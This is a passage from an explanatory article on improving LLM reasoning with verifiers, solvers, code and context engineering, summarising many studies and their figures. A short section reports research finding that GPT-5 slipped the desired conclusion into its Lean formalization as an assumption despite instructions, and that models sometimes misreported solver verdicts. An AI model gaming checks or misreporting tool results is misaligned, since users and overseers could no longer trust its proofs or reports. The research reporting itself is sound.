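| Selection-Inference, with halter and search | 99.4 | 92.0 | 63.4 | 88.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the halter and the search. Splitting selection from inference made little difference to accuracy. On school science questions with irrelevant statements mixed in, the full system scored 72.9%, lower than the 76.2% scored by the whole-proof model with the same additions.

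The split made a much bigger difference to the quality of the chains. On those science questions, the whole-proof model with halter and search made up facts in 40% of the problems, while the Selection-Inference system made up none. In another test, the researchers replaced the statements with ones from an unrelated problem, so a model should have been able to answer only by guessing or from memory. The model that wrote a whole proof and then an answer still got 30.0% right, compared with 9.4% for Selection-Inference with the halter. Selection-Inference's answers evidently depended much more on the statements it was given.

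Creswell and Shanahan call a chain of reasoning connected if every selected statement was either given at the start or inferred at an earlier step. A chain is valid if it is connected and each inference also follows logically from the statements selected for it. The program ensures that chains are connected, apart from rare formatting failures, but it can't ensure that they are valid, because a language model still draws each inference. If the selection contains two unrelated statements, the model may write nonsense, and the value function, which is also a language model, may fail to reject it.

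"Faithful" here means that the computation has the same structure as a logical argument. A reader can see which statements each conclusion came from, but not how the model derived it from them within a single call. The method also needs the relevant statements as input, and although the test sets included them, most real questions come without them.

### Propose, check and try again

Another approach is to check the model's answer, regardless of how the model reached it. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which the model proposes a plan and one or more external verifiers check it. If they find a fault, a controller puts their feedback into a new prompt and the model tries again. The feedback can be a bare rejection, the first error or a full list of errors. The loop ends when all the correctness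 verifiers accept the plan or the attempts run out.

A verifier is sound if it accepts only correct answers. With a sound verifier, the loop never returns a wrong plan, however unreliable the model is. It may return no plan, since it succeeds only if the model eventually proposes a correct one. Kambhampati and colleagues also allow language models to judge style or preference, but not correctness.

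In their Blocksworld tests, the loop solved 82% of problems within 15 rounds, using a standard plan-checking program called VAL. It solved 70% in Logistics, which involves moving packages. When the researchers renamed the actions and objects in Blocksworld, the loop solved only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a workable plan. On a travel-planning test, GPT-3.5 Turbo had succeeded 0.7% of the time with the best earlier prompting methods. The loop raised that rate about sixfold but still failed on most trips.

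Corrêa and colleagues' results have made the claim in the paper's title out of date, but better planning doesn't guarantee correct answers. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview planned better than earlier models but sometimes declared solvable problems impossible. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found that a cheap model could match a reasoning model if a verifier checked its answers and it could try again. On a calendar-scheduling test, o1-mini alone got 94% right for $2.70, while GPT-4o-mini with a verifier and up to 50 attempts got 97% for $2.48.

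### Does the feedback help, or only the verifier?

The loop's success doesn't show which of its parts matter. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) removed or replaced the parts one at a time, using GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four tasks. Two of the tasks were Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same task with misleading names. The third was Game of 24, where the model has to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The fourth was graph colouring, where it has to colour the points of a network with a limited number of colours so that no two linked points share a colour.

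In the self-critique version, GPT-4 judged its own answers and wrote its own feedback. In other versions, a sound verifier did this. In the simplest version, the program kept asking the original question, without mentioning earlier attempts, until the verifier accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
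|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Verifier, "wrong" only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Verifier, first error named | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Verifier, all errors named | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Same question up to 15 times, with verifier | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Same question up to 25 times, with verifier | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Most common of 15 answers, no verifier | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

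Self-critique lowered GPT-4's score on three of the four tasks, mainly because it rejected correct answers. It rejected 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct plans in Mystery Blocksworld, then replaced them with worse ones. On ordinary Blocksworld, it rejected only 15% of correct plans, and self-critique raised the score from 40% to 55%. The effect therefore depended on how well the model could judge answers to each task.

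Self-critique also doesn't guarantee that an accepted answer is right. In Game of 24, GPT-4 accepted 79% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If it proposed 1,000 answers, of which 50 were right, it would accept about 40 right answers and 95 wrong ones at those rates. Only about 29% of the accepted answers would be correct.

A sound verifier raised the score on every task, and most of the gain remained when the model was asked the question again without feedback on its errors. On graph colouring, 15 fresh attempts did slightly better than any kind of feedback. They also used shorter prompts, which didn't include a history of failures. The main exception was Blocksworld, where telling the model its first error raised the score to 87%, compared with 68% for fresh attempts. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gain comes largely from making many guesses and checking them reliably, and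 that the model's main role is to generate ideas.

Simple probability shows why guessing works and where it stops working. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 5% and k = 15, this gives 54%. GPT-4 solved 5% of Game of 24 problems at the first attempt, but reached only 28%, probably because p varies between problems. The model soon solves some of them, but for others p is close to zero and more attempts hardly help.

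### Votes and trees

Self-consistency, a much simpler outer program, samples several chains of thought and returns the most common answer. It needs no verifier, so it works on any question whose answers a program can compare. It improved PaLM's results on arithmetic word problems considerably in 2022, but the last row of the table shows no useful improvement for GPT-4 on these harder tasks. A vote can only find the right answer if the model gives that answer more often than any other, and many of these problems have several correct solutions, which can split the vote. Agreement also doesn't prove that an answer is correct, since a model can make the same mistake repeatedly.

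Tree of Thoughts gives the program more control. It prompts the model for several possible next steps, has the model rate each partial solution on a scale from "sure" to "impossible", and extends the most promising ones. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the tree mainly produces varied prompts, which someone has to design for each type of problem, and that any guarantee comes from an external verifier. In recent tests reported in *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), Tree of Thoughts used 7 to 18 times as many tokens as an ordinary chain of thought, yet scored only 51.9% on a test of writing code.

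### Checking a reasoning model as it writes

These older experiments gave a program control over separate, short calls. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens in a single call, often trying an idea and then dropping it, so a program can't easily detect where one step ends. Bhat and colleagues, including Kambhampati, developed a way to check such a chain of thought without dividing the task in advance.

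At regular intervals, the program copies the model's current context and prompts the model, within that copy, to state what the chain has established so far, such as the moves it has made in a maze. Ordinary code checks these statements while the model keeps writing in the original context. If the code finds a violation, the program deletes everything written since the copy was made, inserts a description of the error and lets the model continue. After five failed corrections, the program returns "No solution".

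The main tests used Qwen3-30B, an open reasoning model, and compared checking during the reasoning with a loop that checked only final answers. The loop used the same verifiers and allowed up to four attempts. Checking during the reasoning raised accuracy from 88.8% to 97.9% on mazes, from 74.8% to 85.3% on questions about maps, and from 64.0% to 76.5% on writing code. Catching an error early evidently helps even when the same verifier would have rejected the final answer.

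The tests also show how much models have improved since GPT-4. Qwen3-30B scored 96.1% on Game of 24 when it checked its own answers, so an external verifier could add little. But checking its own answers didn't help on the map questions, where it scored 73.9% with the checks and 74.7% without them.

Bhat and colleagues also tested models acting as customer-service agents, which look up and change accounts. Here the verifiers enforced a company's written policy. For example, a refund for a cancelled order must go to the original payment source, so the code checks where the refund is going before the agent can issue it. The figures are average scores in percent. In the telecom test, the agents had all the customer's information from the start.

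| Test | Model | Without verifiers | With verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom support | Qwen3-30B | 32.2 | 87.7 |
| Telecom support | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1 | 84.3 |
| Telecom support | GPT-5.4 Mini | 71.5 | 94.7 |
| Travel booking | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.0 | 23.0 |
| Travel booking | GPT-5.4 Mini | 23.5 | 27.8 |
| Travel booking | GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 57.7 |

The gains are large on telecom support and small on travel booking, where the strongest model gained least. On telecom, verifiers based on the written policy alone raised Qwen's score only to 42.1%. It rose to 71.1% when the researchers added rules they had found by studying the agent's failures, and to 87.7% when they also checked that the agent had taken every action the request called for. Rules found this way may work better on the test than on new requests.

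### When a verifier makes things worse

Bhat and colleagues worked out when interrupting a model helps. In their simplified model, a chain is either correct or incorrect at each step. Let δ be the chance that a correct chain goes wrong at the next step, and γ the chance that an incorrect one recovers by itself. In the long run, the chain is correct for this share of the time:

γ / (γ + δ)

With a verifier, the chance of recovering becomes b and the chance of staying correct becomes a, so the share becomes:

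b / (b + 1 − a)

Suppose δ is 2% and γ is 5%. Without a verifier, the chain is correct 71% of the time. If a verifier catches 90% of errors and its feedback repairs half of those, b rises to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.455. If the verifier also never raises a false alarm, a stays at 0.98 and the chain is correct 96% of the time.

If the verifier also objects to half of all correct states, and half of those objections lead the model into an error, then a falls to 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.74. The chain is then correct only 64% of the time, which is worse than with no verifier. GPT-4's self-critique failed in a similar way on graph colouring, where it rejected nearly every correct answer.

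### Who writes the verifier?

A verifier's guarantee covers only the rules programmed into it. In the telecom test, the written policy allowed a data top-up of at most 2 GB, but the task required exactly 2 GB, so an agent could pass every check derived from the policy and still fail the task. The verifier also has to read the model's text correctly before it can check anything. Bhat and colleagues found extraction errors in only 0.04% of the maze states, but a maze position is much easier to extract than a step in a legal argument.

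For Game of 24, the verifier needs only a few lines of arithmetic, but Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers in general can take substantial work to build. In their framework, an expert helps build the verifier once for each type of problem, and a user fills in missing details for each new problem. Where a suitable solver exists, it can also use orders of magnitude less computation than the loop. They recommend the loop for problems that don't fit a solver's formal language, such as planning a trip that has to meet a budget and include varied attractions.

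Language models can now do some of this work. Bhat and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the telecom policy into a formal specification, write verifiers for it in the proof language Lean, and prove that they matched the specification. With these verifiers, Qwen scored 83.8%, close to the 87.7% it reached with human-checked verifiers. A person still has to confirm that the specification matches the policy's meaning, but that is less work than checking all the code.

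Vague rules are harder to turn into code. One policy in a test of agent safety warned against using tools before obtaining "the necessary information", without defining what was necessary. The verifiers raised the agent's safety score from 48.8% to 72.3%, but they also increased token use by 32% and sometimes blocked actions the agent should have taken.

For many questions, such as whether an essay is persuasive or which historical explanation is best, nobody can write an exact verifier. Exact verifiers exist mainly for mathematics, code, formal logic and planning. Except for planning, these are largely the areas where Sprague and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting already helps most. An outer program therefore offers least on the everyday questions where chain-of-thought prompting also adds little.

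## When do solvers and code do better than written steps?

Solvers and code do better than written steps when a problem needs many exact steps and the model can state it correctly in a formal language. The model translates the problem into logical formulas or a computer program, and another program derives the answer. The model doesn't have to find the solution itself, as it does in the loops that check finished answers, but a wrong translation leads to a wrong answer.

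### A valid proof of the wrong claim

Suppose that only night staff at a company get a parking space, and that Omar is on the night staff. These facts don't settle whether Omar gets a space, because the company never promised one to everyone on the night staff. This table gives a correct translation into logic and one with a common mistake.

| English | Correct formula | Mistaken formula |
|---|---|---|
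| Only night staff get a parking space. | ∀x (Parking(x) → Night(x)) | ∀x (Night(x) → Parking(x)) |
| Omar is on the night staff. | Night(omar) | Night(omar) |
| Claim to test: Omar gets a parking space. | Parking(omar) | Parking(omar) |

The symbol ∀x means "for every x", and the arrow means "if … then". The solver tests the claim by adding its opposite, ¬Parking(omar), to the two facts and looking for a contradiction. With the correct formulas it finds none, since Omar could work nights and have no space. Adding the claim itself causes no contradiction either, so the verdict is "uncertain".

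In the mistaken version, the arrow points the wrong way. The two facts now imply that Omar gets a space, so assuming he doesn't get one contradicts them, and the solver reports the claim as proved. The proof is valid, but only for a company where all night staff get a space. The solver can't catch the mistake because it isn't given the English sentence.

### Letting Python do the arithmetic

The first widely used methods of this kind handled arithmetic. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, a few example questions paired with short Python programs. Codex then wrote a program for each new question, and Python ran it to get the answer.

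In program-aided language models (PAL), the model writes a program and an interpreter runs it to get the answer. PAL scored 72.0% on GSM8K, compared with 65.6% for chain-of-thought prompting with the same model. The researchers then replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. Chain-of-thought prompting fell to 23.1%, while PAL still scored 61.2%. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the model's written explanation was nearly the same for the large numbers as for the original ones, so most of the failures came from the arithmetic.

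However, code doesn't correct a wrong plan. In one of the paper's examples, a bakery makes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and takes back 6 unsold ones from a shop. The model's written steps subtracted the 6 returned loaves instead of adding them, which gave 62 rather than 74, and Python would get the same answer from that formula.

In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) developed almost the same method, which scored about 12 points higher on average than chain-of-thought prompting across eight datasets. The gains were largest on questions about company finances, which involve large numbers. On FinQA, one such dataset, Codex's score rose from 40.4% to 64.5%.

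Programs can also repeat an addition 50 times in a few lines of code, whereas a model that writes out all 50 additions has 50 chances to make a mistake. Using a calculator to correct the sums in Codex's written steps raised its GSM8K score from 63.1% to 65.4%, while having it write programs instead raised the score to 71.6%. Writing programs helped GPT-4 less on GSM8K, where its score rose from 92.0% to 97.2%, but raised its FinQA score from 58.2% to 74.0%.

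### Handing over the logic

In *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to logic. A language model translated each problem into the formal language of a suitable solver, such as a theorem prover for general logic or a constraint solver for puzzles about the order of objects. If the solver couldn't run the translation, the system used chain-of-thought prompting instead.

With GPT-4, the solver raised accuracy on four of the five test sets, for example from 68.1% to 79.7% on ProofWriter. On the fifth, PrOntoQA, it lowered accuracy from 98.8% to 83.2%. PrOntoQA problems follow simple chains of rules about invented creatures, and GPT-4 could already solve nearly all of them with written steps. In a separate test on ProofWriter, the solver's advantage generally grew with the number of inferences a problem required.

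Translating questions into formulas was the weak point. GPT-4's formulas ran on only 32.6% of questions from the US law school admission test, and 60.0% of the resulting answers were right. Some formulas had syntax errors, and others ran but confused "above" with "below". Pan and colleagues sent the solver's error messages back to the model, which raised the share of formulas that ran to 39.8%. The accuracy of those formulas fell slightly, to 58.8%, since error messages can help fix a formula's syntax but don't show whether it matches the question.

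### Is the plan or the calculation the hard part?

Writing a program might help simply because it makes the model plan. To test this, Sprague and colleagues separated making a plan from carrying it out. They compared five methods on two sets of arithmetic problems and two sets of logic problems:

- The model answered directly.
- The model wrote ordinary steps.
- The model wrote a formal plan and then gave the answer at once.
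- The model wrote a formal plan and worked through it in writing.
- The model wrote a formal plan and a solver or Python carried it out.

For many models and datasets, having a plan accounted for little of the gain over direct answers. Most of the gain came when the model also worked through the plan in writing, and accuracy usually rose further when a program carried out the plan instead. The researchers therefore call chain of thought a "poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver, and conclude that better tools already exist for the problems on which written steps help most.

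### Have better models closed the gap?

Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with models from 2025, using three sets of problems on which solvers had earlier shown a clear advantage. ProofWriter and PrOntoQA problems required up to five inferences, and LogicalDeduction problems involved putting objects in order, such as cars by age.

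Each model had one attempt per problem. In one condition it wrote out steps and answered, and in the other it wrote formulas, which a solver ran once. If the formulas were invalid, the system guessed at random. Earlier solver systems often let the model revise its formulas or took a vote over several attempts, which made it hard to tell how much the solver itself contributed. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

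| Model | ProofWriter, steps | ProofWriter, solver | LogicalDeduction, steps | LogicalDeduction, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.4 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 98.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| GPT-5 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.2 | 95.0 | 86.3 | 96.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.5 | 88.8 | 89.0 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.8 | 45.0 | 98.0 | 74.0 |

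The solver made almost no difference for the four strongest models. It helped slightly on ProofWriter and hurt slightly on LogicalDeduction, and these models solved every PrOntoQA problem with or without it. When given worked examples, GPT-5 scored 99.6% on ProofWriter using written steps, higher than its score with the solver.

Smaller models' results depended on how well they could write formulas. Qwen3-32B gained on all three sets, but GPT-5-nano lost more than half its accuracy on ProofWriter. The smallest versions of DeepSeek-R1 tried to solve the problems in ordinary language instead of translating them as instructed, so the solver had nothing to run. Wang and colleagues conclude that mid-sized open models can match GPT-5 when they use a solver. This is roughly true for Qwen, but Gemma's overall scores were 10 to 19 points lower than GPT-5's.

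### Longer chains of inference

The solver had a clear advantage on longer problems. The researchers generated new problems that required up to 17 inferences. A program built a logical proof, and a language model then turned the proof's formulas into a short story about, say, a baker. The task was to decide whether a statement was true, false or uncertain.

| Inferences needed | Written steps (% correct) | Solver (% correct) | Solver's advantage (points) |
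|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3 | 96.0 | 0.7 |
| 3–5 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 0.7 |
| 6–9 | 78.7 | 84.0 | 5.3 |
| 10–13 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 8.3 |
| 14–17 | 59.3 | 73.7 | 14.3 |

On the longest problems, both methods did much worse when the correct answer was "true" or "false" than when it was "uncertain". Written steps got 94.1% of the "uncertain" problems right, but only 42.7% of the "true" ones and 29.4% of the "false" ones. The solver got 98.3%, 58.3% and 56.5% right, respectively. "Uncertain" was the correct answer to about 40% of these problems, and a method that fails to find a proof can still give that answer and be right. The overall scores therefore make both methods look better at long proofs than they are.

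Irrelevant rules and facts also lowered accuracy more with written steps than with the solver. On problems with 6 to 9 inferences, adding more of them lowered accuracy from 83.0% to 77.0% with written steps and from 86.7% to 83.7% with the solver. Extra facts that repeated the originals with other people's names had little effect on either method.

The solver's advantage may be smaller on ordinary text. The stories began as formulas, so they are unusually easy to turn back into formulas. Wang and colleagues treat the advantage as an upper limit. The translation prompt also included examples and advice on handling certain sentences, while the prompt for written steps had neither. But the researchers didn't allow retries, and letting the model fix invalid formulas might have improved the solver's results.

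### What went wrong in each method?

Four language models classified 169 wrong answers that GPT-5 gave when it wrote out its steps on these generated problems. They attributed 76.3% to faulty reasoning, 17.8% to invented facts, and 5.9% to empty or incoherent text. Invented facts caused about half of the errors on the shortest problems but 5.0% on the longest, where faulty reasoning caused 82.5%. The "faulty reasoning" category includes misread premises, so some of these errors might also have occurred if the model had translated the problems into code or solver input.

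Written steps can also bring in assumptions from everyday life. In a ProofWriter problem, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly inferred that Bob is green, because he is smart and smart people are green. It then assumed that a person has only one main colour and concluded that Bob isn't white. The right answer was "unknown", since nothing in the problem rules out two colours. A solver would make this mistake only if the model wrote the assumption into the formulas.

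With a solver, the errors came mainly from the translation. The models defined the same property twice, used different names for it in different formulas, or attached a rule to the wrong person. If a model writes that Omar "works nights" in one formula and "is night staff" in another, the solver treats these as unrelated facts and may miss the proof. Wang and colleagues did not count the types of translation error as they did for written steps. Longer problems tend to have more sentences to translate, which would explain why the solver's accuracy also fell on them.

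### Translations that fit the desired answer

A mistranslation can also make a proof easier. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into Lean and prove the answers. When a model did both in one response, it rarely distorted the problem to get a proof. It often reported that it could not settle the question, and 94–98% of its definite answers were right.

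The researchers then separated the two jobs and told the models not to change the translation while writing the proof. GPT-5 still added assumptions in 107 of 909 runs. In more than half of the cases they classified, it added the conclusion itself as an assumption. A program can detect such changes by comparing the two versions of the translation.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its translation, but the translation was sometimes wrong from the start. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question was whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof has to connect Tokyo with the last summer Olympics. R1 translated the premise as if it were about the last Olympics, so there was nothing left to prove. The answer was right and Lean accepted the proof, but the model had skipped the inference that the problem was meant to test.

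*Know Your Limits* (2026) found similar problems in legal reasoning, where models added obligations that weren't in the source text. Sometimes they reported that the solver had returned a definite verdict when running their code gave a neutral one. In other cases the solver returned the right verdict and the model's own reasoning failed.

### Can a program check the translation?

A program can check some translations into logic if the sentences are simple. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) used a hand-built English grammar to derive the possible logical readings of each sentence. A solver then tested whether the model's formula was equivalent to one of them.

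The researchers used small open models to translate three sets of logic problems, and answered a question only if the translation of every sentence in it was confirmed. All of these answers were right, but they covered only 25.5% of the questions in ProofWriter, 56.7% in PrOntoQA and 70.2% in RuleTaker. The researchers had to adapt their rules to how formulas are written in each set, so the method would need more work on new material.

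Some sentences have no single correct translation. "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book. Clark and Katz accept either reading, but the solver may reach different conclusions from them. Choosing the reading the writer meant takes context, which the grammar doesn't use.

### Keeping the written steps and checking them

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) keeps the written chain of thought and uses a solver to check it. A language model translates each step into logic, and the solver tests whether the step follows from what the chain has already established. If it doesn't, the language model looks for a missing premise in the question, a source document or common sense, and the solver tests the step again.

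One example asks whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The chain states that he is at most 18. This doesn't follow from his birth year alone, so VeriCoT adds a premise:

age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

If x is Charlie and y is 2023, Charlie's age is at most 2023 − 2005 = 18, so the step passes. A claim that he is at most 15 would not follow from this premise. Under the source document, people under 21 who live with a parent qualify for the benefit, so the conclusion passes too.

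The main tests used chains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Besides ProofWriter, the tests covered biomedical (BioASQ) and tax law (SARA) questions. The table gives percentages.

| Test | Correct answers overall | Chains that passed | Correct answers among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8 | 45.2 | 94.1 |
| BioASQ | 81.4 | 25.3 | 84.3 |
| SARA | 80.0 | 15.2 | 87.0 |

Passing VeriCoT's check was a much better sign of a right answer on ProofWriter than on BioASQ, where accuracy was only about 3 points higher for answers whose chains passed. Most chains didn't pass, usually because VeriCoT couldn't find adequate support for a step. On SARA, about five in six correct answers came with a chain that failed the check, so a failure there is weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

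After the model revised its chains using the results of the check, the pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%. Accuracy hardly changed, falling 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rising 0.6 and 1.4 points on the other two datasets. The feedback mostly led the model to write chains that were easier to verify.

VeriCoT still relies on a language model to translate the steps and supply the premises. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove only that the translated steps follow from the translated premises. But VeriCoT lists those premises in plain English, so a reader can reject a bad one. A language model acting as judge found 83.9% of the commonsense premises on SARA acceptable.

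### Unreliable inference or unreliable translation?

A simple calculation shows why written steps can win on short problems and solvers on long ones. Suppose a problem has 20 sentences, and any mistake spoils the answer. A model translates each sentence correctly 99% of the time, so the solver gets the right answer with probability:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If the model reasons in writing, it also has to understand the sentences, but it doesn't have to fit them into a formal language. Suppose it understands each one correctly 99.5% of the time and gets each of k inferences right 99% of the time. Its chance of a right answer is:

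0.995²⁰ × 0.99ᵏ

This is about 0.88 for 3 inferences and 0.78 for 15, so written steps do better on the shorter problem and the solver on the longer one. The numbers are invented, but Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern.

Stronger models have become better both at reasoning in writing and at translating problems into formal languages. On ProofWriter, the solver's advantage fell from 11.6 points with GPT-4 to 0.1 with GPT-5, mainly because GPT-5 reasons much better in writing. With a few chances to fix errors, GPT-4 wrote formulas that ran for 85.8% of the problems in FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts. GPT-5's Lean code compiled for about 98% of the FOLIO problems that Kim and colleagues used. These two percentages are not directly comparable because the tests used different formal languages. Code that compiles can also have the wrong meaning, so translation errors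 may now be harder to notice.

With better inference, models can handle longer problems before solvers become useful, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 still needed tools on very deep problems.

With a solver, a reader only has to compare each formula with the sentence it translates, instead of following every inference as they would to trust a written chain. The comparison takes no longer when the proof has 1,000 steps than when it has three.

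## What is the case for shaping the context instead?

Most requests to a language model include neither the formal statement of the problem that a solver needs nor the exact rules that a verifier needs. Context shaping can be used without either, because it changes only what the model reads and leaves the inference to the model. People can have reasons to favor it whether or not they think models reason.

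Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks a model already reasons in its chain of thought and needs no outside logic. "When humans reason, we don't use Lean," he told Quanta Magazine, referring to a language for computer-checked proofs. Subbarao Kambhampati thinks the tokens a model writes add context that makes a good answer more likely, whatever the tokens mean. On either view, better text in the context leads to better answers. But Kambhampati would still want a person or an external verifier to check the answer, because he sees no reason to trust the text that came before it.

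### Steps as an addition to the prompt

Kambhampati hypothesizes that reasoning models perform approximate retrieval, piecing together answers from patterns in their training data that resemble the problem. He doubts that a model describes a reasoning process before it answers. He argues that writing such a description would be much harder for a system trained to predict text than guessing the solution.

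His group makes the wider argument in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* Training usually rewards only the final answer, so nothing ensures that the steps are valid. A phrase like "aha" doesn't show that they are, either. A person who says it has had a change of mind, but when a model writes it, the next forward pass differs only in having one more token in its input. The group concludes that readers shouldn't use the steps to judge an answer. In one of its experiments, people who saw a chain of thought or a summary of it were more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw only the answer.

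The paper suggests treating the steps as a learned addition to the prompt. Let T be the task, M the model and A some added text. For many tasks there may be an A for which:

P(M(T + A) solves T) > P(M(T) solves T)

Training would then teach the model a function f that finds a suitable addition for each task:

A = f(T, M)

Neither formula requires A to be human-readable. The group calls this idea speculative, but it leads to testable predictions.

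If the steps only have to help the model, the most useful text may be hard for people to follow. The group fine-tuned small models on different kinds of traces and asked people to rate how interpretable the traces were. DeepSeek-R1's long, meandering chains produced the most accurate models but got the lowest ratings. The group also points out that R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its chains, and that its accuracy fell when DeepSeek retrained it to write readable English.

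The length of a chain should also depend on how familiar a problem is, not only on how hard it is. The group trained a model on complicated mazes and then gave it grids with no walls between the start and the goal. A search algorithm can solve these with almost no work, but the model often wrote extremely long traces, sometimes until it filled its context.

A third finding is that the group's maze models did well when trained on either correct or swapped traces, but worse when trained on a mix of the two. The group infers that a consistent pattern in the traces may matter more than what they mean. Most of this evidence comes from small models that learned a single task, so it is weaker evidence about general-purpose models.

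### What would count against approximate retrieval?

*Fragile Thoughts* found that wrong arithmetic in the middle of a chain greatly lowered the accuracy of small models, and even Kambhampati's own collaborators found that swapped traces were worse than no traces on word problems. A wrong number should do little harm if the text only triggers recall, so the model was using the information in its steps on those tasks. These results are still compatible with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the tokens carry information the model needs but in a form that readers can't rely on.

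The position paper claims only that the steps need not have a meaning people can interpret. It accepts that they sometimes do, perhaps by coincidence, so a single sensible chain can't refute it. Stronger evidence against this claim would be a general-purpose model whose answers changed as they logically should whenever researchers changed a step, across many tasks. Training that rewarded only answers but still made the steps more valid would also be stronger evidence. In the group's maze experiments, rewarding only answers made them more accurate but did not necessarily make the steps more valid.

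The word "approximate" also needs a limit. If retrieval includes every new combination of known ideas, no answer could ever count against the hypothesis.

### How a verifier moves into training

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers turned the 2022 prompt into a habit. A developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The program scores the answer at the end of each chain the model writes. For a question x, steps z and answer y, training tries to raise the average score:

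J = Σ p(z, y | x) · r(y)

The sum runs over all possible steps z and answers y. Only the answer is scored, with r(y) equal to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the estimate of J is 0.25.

According to Kambhampati's position paper, this method moves the loop of proposing and checking answers from the time of use into training. A loop with a sound verifier blocks every answer the verifier rejects, whereas training makes wrong answers less common but doesn't stop those that remain. Bubeck can therefore be right that a model needs no outside logic when it answers, even if outside programs checked its answers during training. Kambhampati thinks the method explains why reasoning models have improved so steadily at mathematics and coding, where programs can supply clear training signals.

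The same training can lengthen chains for reasons unrelated to better thinking. DeepSeek treated R1's growing chains as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Kambhampati's group replies that the method spreads the score for an answer evenly over its tokens, which alone encourages longer text. For example, a penalty spread over 1,000 tokens is a tenth as large per token as the same penalty spread over 100.

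### A playbook that grows

Context engineering means choosing and revising what a model reads without changing the model. It needs no formal language, so an accountant and a programmer can use the same procedure. People can also read the added text and delete outdated items, which is much harder to do with a model's parameters.

In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built up a "playbook" of short items from a model's own attempts at tasks. An item might record a useful strategy, a fact about a field or a common mistake. Each item has a label and counts of how often it helped or misled the model.

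The model plays three roles in turn. As Generator, it attempts a task and marks which playbook items were useful. As Reflector, it draws lessons from the attempt and its outcome, and as Curator, it turns those lessons into new items. Ordinary code then adds the items, updates the counts and removes near-duplicates. All three roles used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, so none of the playbook's knowledge came from a stronger model.

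The researchers add items to the context instead of having the model rewrite all of it, because rewriting can destroy it. In a test of an earlier method, the context had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy had reached 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the context to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model had scored with no added context.

The main tests were AppWorld, where an agent carries out tasks in simulated apps such as email, and two sets of questions about financial documents. The table gives average scores, in percent, after the playbook was built from training tasks.

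| Added context | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| Solved examples | 46.0 | 69.6 |
| Prompt improved by GEPA, an earlier method | 46.4 | 72.5 |
| Playbook, with correct answers available | 59.4 | 81.9 |
| Playbook, without correct answers | 57.2 | 77.1 |

The playbook worked almost as well on AppWorld without correct answers because the Reflector could learn from whether the agent's code ran or failed. That evidence still came from an outside program, though the program didn't do the inference. Without such signals, the method could lower accuracy. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when the model labeled financial terms and updated its playbook as it went, without correct answers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues add that some tasks need little context. Game of 24, for instance, may need only one reusable rule.

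### Keeping a long prompt out of the context

A playbook adds text, but a model can also do better by reading less at once. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the user's whole prompt as a variable in a Python program. The model first sees only basic information about the prompt, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code that searches the prompt, cuts it into pieces and calls a language model on each piece. The program stores the results in other variables and returns only a short extract of any printed output to the main model's context.

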